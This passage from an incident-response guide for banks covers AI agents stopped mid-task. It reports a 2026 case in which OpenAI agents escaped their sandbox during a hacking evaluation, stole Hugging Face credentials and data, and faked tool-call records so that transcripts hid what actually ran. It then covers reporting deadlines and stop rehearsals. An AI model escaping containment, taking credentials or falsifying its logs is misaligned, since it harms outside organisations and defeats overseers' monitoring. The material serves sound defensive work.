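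#### What Hugging Face did

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion with the help of AI that sorts its security alerts. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced the credentials that the attacker had reached. It then began replacing others as a precaution, which was probably right because the agents had taken so many kinds of credentials that nobody could be sure of identifying them all.

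When OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, it could not revoke them itself and had to ask Hugging Face to do it. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own response. This overlap helped the two companies realise that they were investigating the same incident. A bank should keep an emergency contact for every outside service in its credential inventory, since it will also need those services to revoke the credentials they issued.

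The disclosure gives no times for the revocations, so outsiders can't calculate the revocation window, but it was probably a small part of the incident's total length. By OpenAI's account, the agents first got internal data out of Hugging Face's production systems early on 11 July. The last action that Hugging Face recovered was on the afternoon of 13 July, about 58 hours later. Most of that time fell on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

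#### How far the logs could be trusted

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, in roughly 6,280 groups. These came from the agent's own logs on a sandbox it had been using, according to Hugging Face's technical account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). That was partly luck, since an attacker that erased its traces would have left much less evidence. The count covers only the actions investigators could recover.

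Analysis agents read more than 17,000 of these events in hours, work that Hugging Face says would usually take days. The company first tried leading models from outside providers, but their safety filters blocked the requests because a log full of attack commands looks much the same whether an attacker or an investigator sends it. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model tested and ready before they need it.

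Some of OpenAI's agents tried to falsify its logs. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and found that about 7% contained tool calls the agents had faked. These agents had broken out of their containers and replaced part of the system that ran their commands, so the transcript showed one command while another ran. The investigators found only fakes that were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out that they missed subtler ones.

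OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with the fakes in the transcripts, unless the graders and monitors read a different record. The two accounts agree more closely on deletion. Agents could edit the log files inside their own containers, and some did, but those files weren't the main record. Wijk and colleagues found no case where an agent managed to remove something from its transcript afterwards.

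Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its container had restarted. They didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. The bank's event log would avoid the timing problem because the gateway timestamps every event.

Wijk and colleagues also used AI to read the transcripts, with about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. The AI made it possible to do the work in six days, but the analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Hugging Face published no error rate for its own analysis. A bank that uses a model to list the effects of an incident should have people check a sample of the list against the original events.

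### Reporting deadlines

An organisation's deadlines depend on whether it is a bank or develops the models itself. The two American laws below apply only to frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models, so they don't apply to a bank that only uses an agent.

| Rule | Who reports | First deadline | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks and other financial firms, for major incidents | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it | 72 hours after the first report, then a final report within a month |
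| California: SB 53 | Frontier developers, for critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery | An amended report is optional |
| New York: RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, for critical safety incidents | 72 hours after determining, or reasonably believing, that one occurred | The new state office may require follow-ups |

#### Banks

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the DORA deadlines. If a bank takes more than 24 hours to classify an incident as major, it has four hours from that decision to report it. When a deadline falls on a weekend, many firms can wait until noon on the next working day, but banks can't do this for the first two reports.

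The bank becomes aware of the fault at 09:06 on Monday. If its compliance staff classify the incident as major at 11:00, the first report is due by 15:00. The duplicate refunds may well not count as major, because the bank cancelled most of them, but staff should record how they decided.

The first report is short and covers when and how the bank detected the incident, what happened, and whether the bank has switched to its backup plan. The second adds when the incident began, which business processes it affected, and what temporary measures are in place. The final report must include the root cause, the costs, and any money recovered. A bank that has followed the ten steps will already have most of this information.

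#### Frontier developers

California's deadline applies to any frontier developer, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York has the same 24-hour rule, according to PolicyRisk's summary. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's reporting duty also covers all frontier developers, while some other duties apply only to large ones.

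The July incident did not trigger California's law. A state emergency services official told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, this is because the law covers only death, injury or catastrophic harm and excludes safety evaluations.

The second reason looks weaker. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says the exclusion applies to a model deceiving its developer only if this happens during an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. The harm threshold is a better explanation, because nobody was hurt. An analysis by the California State Assembly puts the law's threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

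OpenAI has since asked California for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. New York's shorter deadline may not help with a similar incident, because the state aligned some of its key definitions with California's, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. For now, an organisation can't rely on a regulator to tell it that an escaped agent has broken into its systems.

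### Rehearsing the stop

A written procedure will contain mistakes that only show up when people use it. The operator may lack permission to suspend the agent, or the payment service's emergency number may be out of date. The bank should rehearse the procedure every few months, and again after any large change to the agent's credentials or harness.

For the refund agent, a rehearsal could use a separate copy that handles invented complaints and pays $1 refunds to test accounts. The copy should use the real gateway, authorization server and payment service, because simulated versions might respond faster. The organiser loads a file of settled complaints at a time the operators don't know, and records exactly how many refunds the agent requests. One or two people need to know about the exercise so they can call it off if a real incident occurs.

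Later rehearsals should be harder. The organiser can run one at a weekend, choose a day when the refunds manager is away, or cut one gateway off from revocation messages. Another could start with a false alarm, to find out how much disruption an unnecessary stop causes. At least one should involve a stolen signing key, even if staff only replace a test key.

The exercise should include the investigation. After the July incident, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warned defenders not to assume that their response tools will work on real attack data. The bank can test this by giving its analysis model the logs of an old attack and checking whether it refuses to analyze them.

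These are the figures to record, with Monday's for comparison.

| Figure | How to measure it | On Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the start of the fault to the alarm | 6 minutes |
| Time to decide | From the alarm to the order | 4 minutes |
| Revocation window | From the order to the last call that any system accepted | 40 seconds |
| Calls after the order | Count in the gateways' and services' own records | 80 |
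| Time to last effect | From the order to the last payment that left | 3 minutes |
| Effects found | Share of the agent's payments that staff listed correctly | 427 of 427 |
| Time to backup | From the order to the first refund by a clerk | 25 minutes |
| Time to restart | From the order to the first approved call | 4 hours 50 minutes |

The bank should record the worst result for each figure as well as the typical one, because a real incident may go as badly as the worst rehearsal. It should also note every system where staff answered "cannot tell". If the revocation window is 40 seconds in five rehearsals and an hour in the sixth, one service is probably still checking only token signatures, and staff have to find out which one.
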